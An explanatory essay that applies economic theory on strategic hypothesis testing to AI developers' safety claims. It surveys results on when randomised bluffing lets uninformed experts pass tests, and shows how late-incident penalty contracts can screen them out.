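# Can rewards tied to test results make AI developers' safety claims refutable?

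## What a safety claim, a tester and a reward on test results are

A safety claim is a developer's statement about how its AI system will behave, for instance that the system gives fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000. The tester is an outside party, such as a regulator, an auditing firm or a large customer, that checks the claim against data and attaches rewards or penalties to the result. A good result may clear a system for release, persuade hesitant buyers or earn a certificate, so developers have a reason to make claims that will pass the test, whether or not they are true.

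Economists have studied an abstract version of this problem since the 1990s. One person claims to know the probabilities of future events, and another has to decide from the data alone whether to believe him. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015), a survey of the field, describes this as "strategic hypothesis testing". It is strategic because, unlike in ordinary statistics, the person making the claim has an interest in the result, knows how the tester will judge the claim, and can choose it accordingly. The theorists wrote mostly about forecasters and scientists, but their terms also apply to AI developers.

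### What it takes to refute a claim

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientific statements are those that data can reject. His main example was "All swans are white". No number of white swans proves the statement, because the next swan may be black, but one black swan shows that it is false. The economists Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) point out in *Falsifiability* that this idea is also part of the Daubert standard, which American courts use to keep unsound expert testimony out of trials.

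In Popper's strict sense, a claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation entirely, so that making the observation would refute it. Probability statements do not do this. The statement "this coin lands heads half the time" makes a thousand tails in a row extremely unlikely, but it is compatible with that and every other possible run of tosses. Popper conceded that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification".

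The usual solution to this problem goes back to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held in 1843 that an event of extremely small probability should count as physically impossible. On Cournot's principle, a thousand tails in a row refute the claim that the coin is fair. Statisticians reason similarly when they reject a hypothesis because the data would have been very improbable if it were true.

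The principle has to be applied with care, though. Shafer, an emeritus professor at Rutgers University who works on the foundations of probability, notes that very improbable things happen constantly. For example, each lottery ticket has only a tiny chance of winning, yet somebody wins. Shafer's remedy is to treat a test as a series of imaginary bets against a forecaster, which can be a theory, a person or an artificial intelligence. A bettor who multiplies the stake many times over has discredited the forecaster, but only if the bets were placed before the outcomes. A safety tester therefore has to say in advance which results will count against the claim.

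### Three forms of safety claim

"This failure never happens" has the same form as "all swans are white". One harmful answer refutes it, while even a thousand harmless answers do not prove it. The claim is clear but very strong. It is false if the system fails once in a billion uses, even if nobody would mind a failure that rare.

"The failure rate is below *r*" is a more modest claim, and no test result contradicts it outright. Suppose a developer claims a rate below one in 10,000, and the tester runs 10,000 prompts, each with the same independent chance of producing a failure. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, five or more failures would occur in about 0.4 per cent of such tests. A tester who has decided beforehand to treat any result with a probability below 1 per cent as impossible can then reject the claim after five failures. A test with no failures is weaker evidence for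 the claim than it looks, because a system with a rate of exactly one in 10,000 would produce that result about 37 per cent of the time, and a system with twice that rate would do so about 14 per cent of the time.

The most detailed claim is a full forecast of outcomes, which Olszewski and Sandroni call a theory. They define it as a function that takes any record of past results and returns a probability for each possible result of the next test. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities the theory gives to each result in turn. If a theory gives each prompt a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, the record "pass, pass, fail" has probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or just under 1 per cent. A different theory might have failures come in clusters, with the chance of failure rising to one half after the first. In this setting, a theory is falsifiable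 if, after any finite record, it gives some continuation probability zero. "This failure never happens" is the special case that gives failure a probability of zero at every step.

Much of the economic theory concerns full forecasts. A claim that a rate is below *r* is compatible with many different forecasts, so the tester has less to check, and a theorem about full forecasts does not automatically apply to it.

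### The order of play

The basic model has two players. The expert is the one who makes the claim, which in the case of AI means the developer. Play runs as follows:

1. The tester offers a contract, that is, a schedule of payments and penalties that depends on the claim and on the data.
2. The expert accepts or refuses. Refusing pays nothing and costs nothing.
3. An expert who has accepted announces a claim before any data exist, and cannot revise it later.
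4. The data arrive.
5. The players settle up as the contract prescribes.

In the simplest contract in Olszewski and Sandroni's *Falsifiability*, the tester pays an expert a reward worth *u* for announcing a falsifiable theory and imposes a penalty worth *d* if the data later contradict it. The expert ends with *u* if the theory survives and *u* − *d* if it does not. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, the expert gains 1 or loses 19. In Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), the tester also hires someone who may be an expert and pays him according to the observed performance of his theory, but an informed expert can gather more information.

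Once the data are in, an expert with a verification contract can gain but not lose, while an expert with a refutation contract can lose but not gain. Payments made when the expert announces the claim do not affect this classification. A developer that pays an entry fee and later collects a bonus for good results has a verification contract, and one that receives a fee at the start and faces a fine for bad results has a refutation contract. The gain or loss need not be in cash. It can also be gaining or losing permission to release a product.

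### Knowledge, ignorance and the worst case

An informed expert knows the true probabilities of the outcomes, while an uninformed expert knows nothing about them. Some versions are less extreme. *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007), for example, allows the informed expert a small margin of error. The tester does not know the probabilities and cannot tell which kind of expert they are facing.

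Economists distinguish risk, where a person can put probabilities on what may happen, as at a roulette table, from uncertainty, where the information is too vague for that. They usually credit the distinction to Frank Knight's work of 1921. The informed expert faces risk, so he can calculate his expected payoff from a contract and accept if it is high enough. The uninformed expert faces uncertainty, so he has no probabilities to use in that calculation.

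The models therefore need another rule for him, and the common choice is worst-case evaluation. He works out what he can expect from the contract under the least favourable data, and accepts only if even that leaves him no worse off than refusing. This rule is extremely cautious, and few companies follow it. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that discusses recent legal scholarship, singles it out as perhaps the strongest assumption in one paper of this kind. An expert this cautious should be the easiest to deter, so a contract that fails to deter him will not deter a bolder one. But showing that a contract deters him is weaker evidence that it would deter a real developer, which might still sign if it merely thinks bad data unlikely.

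Timid as he is, the uninformed expert has one resource left, which is to choose his claim at random. *Contracts and uncertainty* contains an example that shows how this works. The expert announces the probability of a single event. If he says 0.5 or more, he gains when the event happens and pays when it does not; if he says less than 0.5, it is the other way round. The amounts also vary a little with the exact number. An informed expert who tells the truth can expect to gain at least 0.1. An uninformed expert who settles on any one number risks a loss of at least 0.4. But he can also toss a fair coin between 0.50 and 0.49, with these results:

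| Announcement | Payoff if the event happens | Payoff if it does not | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +1.35 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0.49 | −1.14 | +1.34 | −1.14 |
| Coin toss between the two (expected payoff) | about +0.105 | about +0.095 | about +0.095 |

The expert still doesn't know how likely the event is, but he knows the odds of his own coin. He can expect a gain whether or not the event happens, so his ignorance of the event no longer affects his decision to sign. The tester can't see the coin, only a number that looks the same as one based on careful study. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that this strategy works against a wide class of contracts.

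A tester can mistakenly reject a true claim, which statisticians call a type I error, or pass someone who knows nothing. A test controls type I error if it is unlikely to reject the probabilities that actually generated the data. A tester using a test without this property would punish honest developers for bad luck. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, call a test manipulable if an expert can pick a claim at random in a way that makes it unlikely to fail, whatever the data turn out to be. Such a test may still work well on claims from people who are not trying to beat it.

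Screening is meant to avoid the problem before any data arrive. The tester designs a contract that an informed expert will accept and an uninformed one will refuse, so the expert's choice reveals which kind they are. Insurers do something similar when they offer a cheap policy with a large excess, which appeals mainly to customers who know they seldom have accidents. This works because the customers can estimate their risks. Theorists disagree about whether screening can also work on an expert who faces uncertainty they can't quantify.

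### Why scoring rules do not keep out the ignorant

Scoring rules are a well-established way to pay for honest forecasts. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a number, which can serve as a payment. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by announcing the probabilities she believes, and as strictly proper if every other announcement gives a lower expected score. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists took up such rules in the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

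The standard example is the Brier score, which began in weather forecasting. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) uses a version in which the score is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities, minus 1. A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores less. If a developer knows its system has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test, its expected score is highest when it reports that probability. Its expected score is −0.18 if it says 90 per cent, −0.26 if it says 70 per cent and −0.20 if it says the system is certain to pass.

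A developer that knows nothing can say 50 per cent and score −0.5 whether the system passes or fails, so it takes no risk. That score is worse than −0.18, and *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* uses the fact that such rules reward expertise as well as honesty, which gives an expert a reason to gather information. But the lower payment doesn't keep the ignorant developer from signing. Since no score is above zero, the tester has to add a fixed sum to get anyone to sign. Some informed experts will know that the true chance is 50 per cent, and they too expect −0.5, so a contract that every informed expert will accept has to add at least 0.5. With that sum added, the ignorant developer can also sign, say 50 per cent and never lose.

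The tester could offer a smaller fixed sum, such as 0.3. The ignorant developer would then lose 0.2 for certain by saying 50 per cent, and would risk losing more by saying anything else. But every informed expert whose true probability lies between about 18 and 82 per cent would stay away too. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, accept a restriction of this sort and work out which limits on what the expert might know make screening possible. Sandroni (2014), in *At Least Do No Harm*, has a weaker aim. His contract lets uninformed experts in but gives them a reason to repeat what the tester believed at the start, so that they do no damage.

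All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) studies experts who also have a stake in the decision their forecast will influence, and finds that they usually have an incentive to misreport. A developer that wants to release its system has such a stake, and its gain from release can be much larger than the loss in score from misreporting. Suppose the developer knows that its system has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the tester will approve only systems with a forecast of 1 per cent or less. Announcing 1 per cent instead of 10 lowers the expected Brier score by about 0.016. If release is worth more than that to the developer on the same scale, it does better by giving the false forecast.

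## The case that rewards on test results cannot make claims refutable

A scoring rule does not keep out experts who know nothing, because a forecast of 50 per cent carries no risk. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that applying Popper's criterion does not solve this problem. Even if the tester accepts only claims that rule something out, and imposes a heavy penalty if the excluded event happens, such an expert can choose one at random so that it is very unlikely to be contradicted, whatever the data turn out to be.

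### One ball from an urn

Their argument starts with an urn that holds balls of *n* colours, from which the tester will draw one ball. The expert is informed if he has seen the urn's contents and uninformed otherwise. The tester wants to know the proportions, but if the expert says that every colour is possible, no draw can prove him wrong. So she requires him to call at least one colour impossible. As before, he earns *u* for his claim and pays a larger penalty *d* if a colour he called impossible is drawn.

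The contract requires the expert to call one colour impossible, so even an informed expert has to make a false claim when the urn contains every colour. His best choice is the rarest. The rarest of *n* colours can't make up more than 1/*n* of the balls, so his expected payoff is at least *u* − *d*/*n*, and exactly that if all colours are equally common. For every informed expert to accept the contract, whatever the urn holds, *u* must therefore be at least *d*/*n*.

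An uninformed expert who rules out red loses in the worst case, when the ball is red. But he can choose the colour to rule out at random, with the same chance for each. The chance that he ruled out the ball's actual colour is then 1/*n*, whatever that colour is. His expected payoff is therefore *u* − *d*/*n* for every possible ball, and so for every possible urn. This is zero or more exactly when *u* is at least *d*/*n*, so any contract that every informed expert accepts is also acceptable to him.

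Suppose there are ten colours, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 8. An informed expert with an evenly mixed urn has a 10 per cent chance of being refuted and expects 0.2. The ignorant expert also expects 0.2. If the tester raised the penalty to 20, the ignorant expert would expect −1 and stay away, but so would every informed expert who knows that even the rarest colour makes up more than 5 per cent of the balls.

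The result therefore depends on requiring *every* informed expert to accept the contract. A tester who is willing to lose the experts with evenly mixed urns can use the higher penalty. An uninformed expert who judges contracts by the worst case will then refuse to sign.

### Endless data

One ball is very little evidence, and a bluffer might be expected to do worse as data accumulate. Olszewski and Sandroni's Proposition 1 covers the opposite extreme, in which the tester collects and checks results forever. However many results have come in, later ones must still be able to falsify the expert's theory, so one risky prediction at the start is not enough.

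The other assumptions also favour the tester. The expert does not discount the future, so a penalty in the distant future hurts him as much as one tomorrow. The penalty can be as large as the tester likes and the reward as small. If he announces any particular theory for certain, his worst case is *u* − *d*, a loss. Yet the two authors prove that he can choose his theory at random in a way that gives him a positive expected payoff on every possible sequence of data. He proceeds as follows:

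1. He divides the future tests into consecutive blocks, each longer than the one before.
2. For each block he draws one pattern of results at random, with all patterns of that length equally likely.
3. He announces the theory that the results behave like tosses of a fair coin, except that the pattern he drew for each block never occurs in that block.

The theory is falsifiable because there is always another block ahead that has a forbidden pattern. The data contradict the theory only if the results in some block match that block's entire forbidden pattern.

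Suppose the tests are pass/fail and come in blocks of 8, 9, 10 and so on. The first eight tests have 256 possible patterns, and the expert forbids one, drawn at random. If the first seven results match that pattern, his theory gives the matching eighth result a probability of zero. Whatever the real results are, the chance that they match the forbidden pattern is 1/256 for the first block, 1/512 for the second, 1/1,024 for the third and so on. The chance that any block matches is at most the sum of these, 1/128. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 100, his expected payoff is therefore at least 1 − 100/128, or about 0.22.

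A tester who raises the penalty only makes the expert start with a longer block:

| Penalty (reward 1) | Length of first block | Chance of contradiction, at most | Lower bound on expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 tests | 1/128 | about 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 15 tests | 1/16,384 | about 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 tests | 1/1,048,576 | about 0.05 |

The calculation does not depend on the coin, though a safety tester might dismiss a developer who compares its system to one. The chance of contradiction would be the same if the developer claimed that each test has a 99 per cent chance of a pass and forbade the same random patterns.

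Olszewski and Sandroni's result is about experts who choose a theory for the payment. They do not conclude that falsifiability is an empty idea. If an honest expert wants to find out whether his theory is wrong, it matters a great deal whether data could contradict it.

### Demanding bolder claims

Ruling out one odd pattern in 256 is hardly a claim, so a tester could reasonably demand more. Olszewski and Sandroni answer this objection with a second version of the urn, in which the expert must call *j* of the *n* colours impossible.

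An informed expert now names the *j* rarest colours. Together they make up at most *j*/*n* of the balls, so every informed expert will sign if *u* is at least *d* × *j*/*n*. The ignorant expert picks *j* colours at random. Each colour has a *j*/*n* chance of being on his list, so he too breaks even or better under exactly that condition.

For example, if an urn holds an even mix of ten colours and the expert must exclude five, even a well-informed expert is refuted half the time. To keep such experts, the tester can't set the penalty at more than twice the reward, and at that level an ignorant expert breaks even. If the tester demands nine exclusions, so that the expert has to name the ball's colour, the penalty can be only about 1.1 times the reward. Demanding more exclusions makes the claim easier to refute, but the tester has to lower the penalty to keep well-informed experts.

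In this version, the expert still chooses which outcomes to exclude. A tester who cares about safety rather than knowledge could choose them herself, but that aim requires a different contract.

### Rewards for success

The tester could also use a verification contract, which pays for good results instead of punishing bad ones. Olszewski and Sandroni prove in Proposition 2 that if every informed expert accepts such a contract, an uninformed expert accepts it too.

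A contract with a single test shows why. A developer pays 0.5 to enter, predicts a pass or a fail, and collects 1 if the prediction is right. A developer that knows the odds predicts the more likely result and is right at least half the time, so it never expects a loss. One that knows nothing can toss a coin and be right half the time, whether the system passes or fails, so it breaks even on average. If the tester raises the fee to 0.6, the ignorant developer stays away, but so does every developer that knows its chance of passing lies between 40 and 60 per cent.

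For longer and more complicated contracts, the proof uses an imaginary game. The expert plays against an opponent called Nature, who picks the data and wants his payoff to be as low as possible. Whatever one side gains the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Both sides may randomise. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose Nature has to choose first, and the expert learns the probabilities with which it picks the data. He is then in the position of an informed expert. He announces those probabilities as his theory and expects at least zero, because every informed expert finds the contract acceptable.
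2. Nature therefore has no random strategy that would hold the expert below zero once he knew it.
3. Under certain conditions, a mathematical result called the minmax theorem applies. In a zero-sum game with randomisation, a player can secure as much by moving first as by moving second.
4. So the expert has some random choice of theory that gives him at least zero against anything Nature does, including every single sequence of data. He needs no knowledge to use it.

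In *Calibration*, a survey of this literature, Foster and Vohra (2011) trace such results to the fact that randomising gives Nature no extra power, because a lottery over probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. If Nature had a random strategy that no forecaster could beat, and announced it, a forecaster could adopt it as his forecast.

The third step requires conditions on the payoffs. The minmax theorem always holds when both players have finitely many options. Here the expert can choose among infinitely many theories and the data never end, so Olszewski and Sandroni use a version that Ky Fan published in 1953, which requires a form of continuity. For Proposition 2 they assume that payoffs are bounded and continuous in two senses. First, a theory must earn nearly the same on two sequences of data that agree for a very long time, so payments that depend on the remote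 future must be small. A contract that ends after a fixed number of tests always meets this condition. Second, two theories with nearly the same forecasts must earn nearly the same on the same data. A bonus with a sharp threshold, such as one for forecasts of 1 per cent or less, can violate this condition, but if payments are bounded, the argument still shows that the ignorant expert can come as close to breaking even as he likes.

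In Proposition 3, the expert starts out ignorant but can learn the true probabilities at a cost *c* before he announces his theory. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that, given mild technical conditions, he prefers to stay ignorant under any verification contract, however small *c* is.

Suppose the tester pays a bonus of 1 if the data fall within a range to which the expert's theory gave a probability of 95 per cent. An expert who has studied the system and reports the truth expects to receive 0.95. If the study costs him 0.01, he is left with 0.94. By the minmax argument, an expert who skips the study can choose a theory at random in a way that gives him an expected bonus of more than 0.94, whatever the data turn out to be.

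Proposition 3 depends more on worst-case evaluation than Proposition 2 does. The expert values knowledge by the least favourable thing he might discover. In the single-test contract above, that would be a 50 per cent chance of passing, and knowing this would not help him do better than tossing a coin. But a developer that expects to find a chance near 0 or 100 per cent would pay to learn which, since knowing would raise its chance of winning the bonus from a half to almost one. A less pessimistic developer might therefore invest in knowledge. For Proposition 2, less pessimism only makes the ignorant expert more willing to sign.

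The minmax argument works for verification contracts because the expert keeps whatever he has already earned. A change in the data far in the future can only cost him later bonuses, so a slight change in Nature's strategy can't make his expected payoff drop suddenly. Under a refutation contract it can, because the penalty may come at any time, however late. The contract in Proposition 1 is a refutation contract, so its proof needs the explicit construction with blocks. The minmax argument also doesn't rule out a refutation contract that screens, and Olszewski and Sandroni show in the same paper that a specially designed one does.

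### Calibration and other statistical tests

The idea that an ignorant forecaster can pass a serious test is older than *Falsifiability* and came from work on calibration, a popular way to judge weather forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other number she uses. To calculate her calibration score, the tester squares the difference between each number and the actual share of rainy days among the days she used it, then averages the results, weighted by how often she used each number. A perfect score is zero.

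In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against Nature. They found that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can bring this score as close to zero as he likes on any sequence of wet and dry days, but only by randomising his forecasts. If he followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and keep the day dry otherwise, and his forecasts would be badly wrong in both directions.

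Their later survey contains a short proof similar to the one for verification contracts. The forecaster uses only numbers on a grid, such as 0, 10 and 20 per cent. If he knew Nature's random strategy, he could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the grid, and he would be calibrated up to the rounding error. By the minmax theorem, he can do about as well without knowing the strategy. A finer grid makes the error smaller.

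Calibration is also a weak standard in itself. The survey compares three forecasters in a place where it rains every second day. The table gives their long-run scores, including the Brier score in its simplest form, the average squared error, for which lower is better:

| Forecasts on dry and wet days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
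| 0% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is far more useful than the first, but has the worse calibration score. The refinement score measures how well a forecaster sorts the wet days from the dry ones, and the Brier score is the sum of the calibration and refinement scores. Foster and Hart recommend in *Calibeating* that testers use the Brier score, because anyone can achieve good calibration but refinement takes expertise. Switching to a different calibration formula would not help. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a forecasting procedure that is calibrated in the usual sense is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule.

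The Brier score does not give the tester a pass mark, however. Foster and Vohra point out that scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't show whether a single forecaster knows the truth, because the best possible score depends on the process being forecast. A Brier score of 0.25 is a sign of ignorance if rain comes every second day, but it is the best anyone can do if each day's weather is like the toss of a fair coin. A tester who doesn't know which process produces the weather can't tell from that score whether the forecaster knows the truth.

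She could instead look for patterns. Suppose the weather always alternates between two wet days and two dry ones. A constant forecast of 50 per cent is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days taken separately. But the forecast fails on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. Foster and Vohra describe a 2003 proof by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks at once. Such a list can include every check that a computer program could carry out.

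In the same year Sandroni generalised the result beyond calibration. His theorem covers any test that ends after a fixed number of periods and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If a truthful forecaster passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent, an ignorant one can too, whatever the data. For example, a tester who has a single observation and wants to fail truthful forecasters no more than 1 per cent of the time can only reject a forecast that gave the actual result a probability of 1 per cent or less, so anyone who says 50 per cent will pass.

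Later work removed the fixed time limit. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) report in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that some tests can't be passed by an ignorant expert, but these tests have to use predictions that depend on data not yet observed when the tester rejects the theory. A tester who hears forecasts only one period ahead can't run them. In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) allowed the tester to wait for an infinite sequence of results before deciding. If the expert forecasts one period at a time and a true expert is likely to pass, an ignorant one can still pass any "Borel" test, a class that includes every test built up from simple checks in countably many steps. Shmaya also found an exception, but it relies on the axiom of choice and gives a real tester no procedure to follow.

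### What a fixed number of tests can show

A tester who receives a complete theory at the start can examine what it would have predicted after results that never occurred. The tests in Sandroni's and Shmaya's theorems do not do this. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) therefore allows any test that a true theory is likely to pass.

Even so, no test can discredit a strategic expert within a fixed number of periods if he may announce any theory. Suppose a true theory passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and the tester will see at most a million results. Then an ignorant expert can randomize his choice of theory so that, whatever the results are, he passes with a probability as close to 95 per cent as he likes. Real testers have finite data, so this theorem is closer to practice than the ones about infinite sequences.

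The proof ends the test after the last period and treats the expert as passing if the tester has not rejected him by then. This makes the record finite, so the continuity condition holds and the minmax theorem applies. An expert who knew the true probabilities would announce them and pass with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so an ignorant expert can pass with a probability arbitrarily close to that.

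The theorem even covers tests that no ignorant expert could keep passing forever on all data. The expert only has to decide at the start how many results he needs to pass on. A random strategy that passes for a million results may fail later, so he needs an upper limit on the size of the tester's data set, which a developer can often guess from the tester's budget.

The result still holds under some restrictions on the theories. For example, the tester might allow only exchangeable theories, in which the probability of a record depends on the number of failures and not on their order. This would be natural if she draws her prompts at random from a large pool. Under one exchangeable theory, every possible number of failures is equally likely, so with 99 tests each number from 0 to 99 has a probability of 1 per cent. If the tester wants to accept this theory at least 95 per cent of the time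 when it is true, she can't reject it for more than five of the hundred possible totals. The expert can protect himself against those five by sometimes announcing a different theory.

The example also shows a limit of the theorem. The forecast that any number of failures is equally likely is little more than an admission of ignorance, and nobody would release a product because of it. The tester in these models wants to know whether the expert knows the probabilities, and she has to accept an alarming theory as readily as a reassuring one. The theorem also requires the set of admissible theories to be convex, meaning that a lottery between two admissible theories is also admissible. Simple claims about a constant failure rate do not form a convex set. A lottery between a system that always passes and one that always fails has no constant failure rate, because the first result reveals all the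 others.

Keeping the test secret is a common precaution, but it helps only if the expert can't anticipate the test. If he knows how likely the tester is to choose each test, he can do as well as he would against a known test. If both sides choose simultaneously, the outcome may depend on who better predicts the other's choice. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two results in which the expert can secure a nearly 3/8 chance of passing if he anticipates the test, but no more than 2/8 if the tester anticipates how he will randomise. The example is not a model for practice, however, because its tests may reject a true theory up to 5/8 of the time.

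Even unlimited data would give the tester only limited help. Suppose she has some belief about how likely different sequences of results are. For any such belief, and any test that is likely to accept a true theory, the ignorant expert can randomise so that he will probably pass on almost all the data she considers likely. Some sequences may still expose him, but she considers them unlikely to occur.

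### How hard it is to bluff

These theorems differ in how useful they would be to an actual bluffer. He could carry out the strategy in Proposition 1 with only a source of random numbers. The proofs that use the minmax theorem show that a suitable random strategy exists, but not how to find it, and finding it can be harder than running the test.

A bluff that is possible in principle may be out of reach for anyone with limited computing power. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test that Fortnow and Vohra designed to show this. The tester reads the string of results as a number followed by a list of its possible factors. If the factors are correct, she fails any forecaster who did not give that string a high probability. Checking the factors takes little time, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass. But a forecaster who doesn't know them would have to factor large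 numbers to pass, and many commercial encryption systems rely on how difficult that is. Foster and Vohra suggest that testers should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

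## The case that the right penalties can make claims refutable

The same paper that shows how an ignorant expert can get round Popper's criterion also describes a contract that deters him. Like the contract that failed, it pays the expert for announcing a theory and penalises him if the data go against it, but it doesn't require him to call any outcome impossible. The tester watches for one kind of event, to which every theory must assign a low probability if it comes late enough.

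### A penalty for a late first incident

In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni use Popper's example of swans. A tester sees one swan per period and looks for a long run of white swans followed by one of another colour. No finite run of white swans rules this out. But under any theory, the probabilities that the first non-white swan appears in the first period, in the second, in each later period, or never add up to 1. So the probability that it appears, but only after at least *m* white swans, shrinks towards zero as *m* grows.

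For an AI system, a white swan can stand for a period without an incident, such as a day without a harmful answer. The contract then works as follows:

1. The tester sets a penalty of 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and a payment of 0.1. The payment has to be larger than the tolerance, and the two authors keep it below half the penalty.
2. The expert announces a full forecast and receives the payment.
3. The tester calculates a deadline from the forecast. This is the smallest number of clean periods for which the forecast gives a probability of at most 0.05 that the first incident comes after them.
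4. If the first incident comes after the deadline, the expert pays the penalty. If it comes earlier, or never, he pays nothing.

Suppose a developer claims that each period has an independent 0.01 chance of an incident. An incident will then happen eventually, and the chance that the first one comes after at least *m* clean periods is 0.99^*m*. This first falls below 0.05 at 299 periods, so that is the deadline. For a claimed rate of 0.001, the deadline is 2,995 periods. If a developer claims its system will never have an incident, the deadline is zero, so any incident triggers the penalty.

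An informed developer that announces the true probabilities has at most a 5 per cent chance of paying, so whatever its forecast, it expects a net gain of at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. Unlike the expert with an evenly mixed urn, the developer can announce what it knows and still expect to gain.

### Why random claims do not help

An ignorant expert who announces a single claim for certain loses 0.9 in the worst case, when the first incident comes just after his deadline. Randomising rescued him under the earlier contract. Suppose he tries it again and claims a rate of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, each with a probability of one third. The deadlines are 299, 2,995 and 29,956 periods, which gives these results:

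| First incident | Chance of paying the penalty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Periods 1 to 299 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Periods 300 to 2,995 | 1/3 | −0.23 |
| Periods 2,996 to 29,956 | 2/3 | −0.57 |
| Period 29,957 or later | 1 | −0.90 |
| Never | 0 | +0.10 |

Including even lower rates would make long deadlines more likely, but every claim he might draw would still have a finite deadline, so after enough clean periods the chance that his claim's deadline has passed reaches 99 per cent. If the first incident comes then, he will almost certainly have to pay. However he randomises, his worst-case expected payoff comes as close to −0.9 as it would if he had picked one claim.

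Under the earlier contract, each record contradicted only a small share of the theories he might have drawn. By contrast, a late incident counts against every claim with an earlier deadline.

The minmax argument fails here because the expert and Nature are in effect playing a game in which the higher number wins. The expert wants a deadline later than the incident, and Nature wants an incident later than the deadline, so each would benefit from choosing second. The continuity that the argument needs is also missing. As the first incident moves further into the future, the record increasingly resembles one with no incidents, on which the expert keeps his 0.1. But he loses almost 0.9 on every record whose first incident comes late enough.

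### Why a reward cannot do the same job

The tester could try to rewrite the contract as a reward by charging the expert 0.9 at the start and paying him 1 if his claim survives, so that he would again end with 0.1 or −0.9. But she would have trouble knowing when to pay. If the first incident comes before the deadline, she can pay at once. If the deadline passes without an incident, the claim might survive forever or fail the next day. If she never pays in that case, an expert who knows that the system is perfectly safe will refuse the contract. If she pays after a further wait, a later incident costs the expert nothing, and the results on verification contracts apply.

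Olszewski and Sandroni prove a more general version of this in *A nonmanipulable test*. An ignorant expert can manipulate any test that is likely to pass a true theory and in which every pass is final by some finite date. A test in which every rejection is final by some finite date, but a pass may never become final, can be immune to this manipulation.

*Falsifiability* concludes that Popper was right to see an asymmetry between verification and refutation, and that refutation is the better guide for research. But it finds the asymmetry in the contracts, since some refutation contracts screen out ignorant experts, while no verification contract that meets the paper's conditions does.

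A penalty is not enough by itself, since the contract based on Popper's criterion is also a refutation contract and fails to screen. The successful contract relies on Cournot's principle instead. An incident after 299 clean periods does not contradict a claimed rate of 0.01, but the tester treats it as a refutation. Whitmeyer and Zhang argue that even Popper's criterion can expose worthless theories if an informed expert can gather more information.

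### Understated risks go unpunished

Suppose a developer claims an incident rate of 0.001 per period and has an incident in period 5. If the claim were true, the chance of an incident within five periods would be about 0.5 per cent, so many statisticians would reject the claim. Under this contract the developer pays nothing, because the incident came long before the deadline of period 2,995.

The contract penalises only incidents that come surprisingly late, which suggest that a system is safer than its developer said. A developer that knows its true rate does better by understating it, while one that overstates it out of caution can expect a heavy loss:

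| True rate | Claimed rate | Chance of paying the penalty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | about 5% | +0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | almost 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | about 5% | +0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | about 74% | −0.64 |

Olszewski and Sandroni point out that an informed expert has little to gain by lying if the tolerance is very small. An expert can receive at most the payment of 0.1, and an honest one expects at least 0.05, so lying can add at most 0.05. This is reassuring if the expert cares only about the contract, but a developer that could win customers by claiming a low rate has a much stronger reason to lie.

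The tester can repair this weakness by adding a second test. *A nonmanipulable test* explains that a test an ignorant expert can't manipulate stays that way if the tester combines it with others. For instance, she could also impose the penalty if an incident occurs within the first 51 periods, which has a probability of about 5 per cent under a claimed rate of 0.001. She could raise the payment to 0.15 to compensate honest developers for the extra risk. A developer that claims 0.001 when its true rate is 0.01 would then have about a 40 per cent chance of an early incident, and would expect to lose about 0.25.

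She would still need the penalty for late incidents. Without it, a developer that knows nothing could claim an incident rate of 10 per cent and never pay a penalty, since an incident in the first period would be quite likely under that claim. The claim would do little for sales, but the developer would still receive the payment.

### How pessimistic the ignorant expert has to be

An ignorant expert refuses the contract because he judges it by the worst case, in which an incident follows a long clean run. The impossibility results also hold for more optimistic experts, but the result for the late-incident contract might not hold for them.

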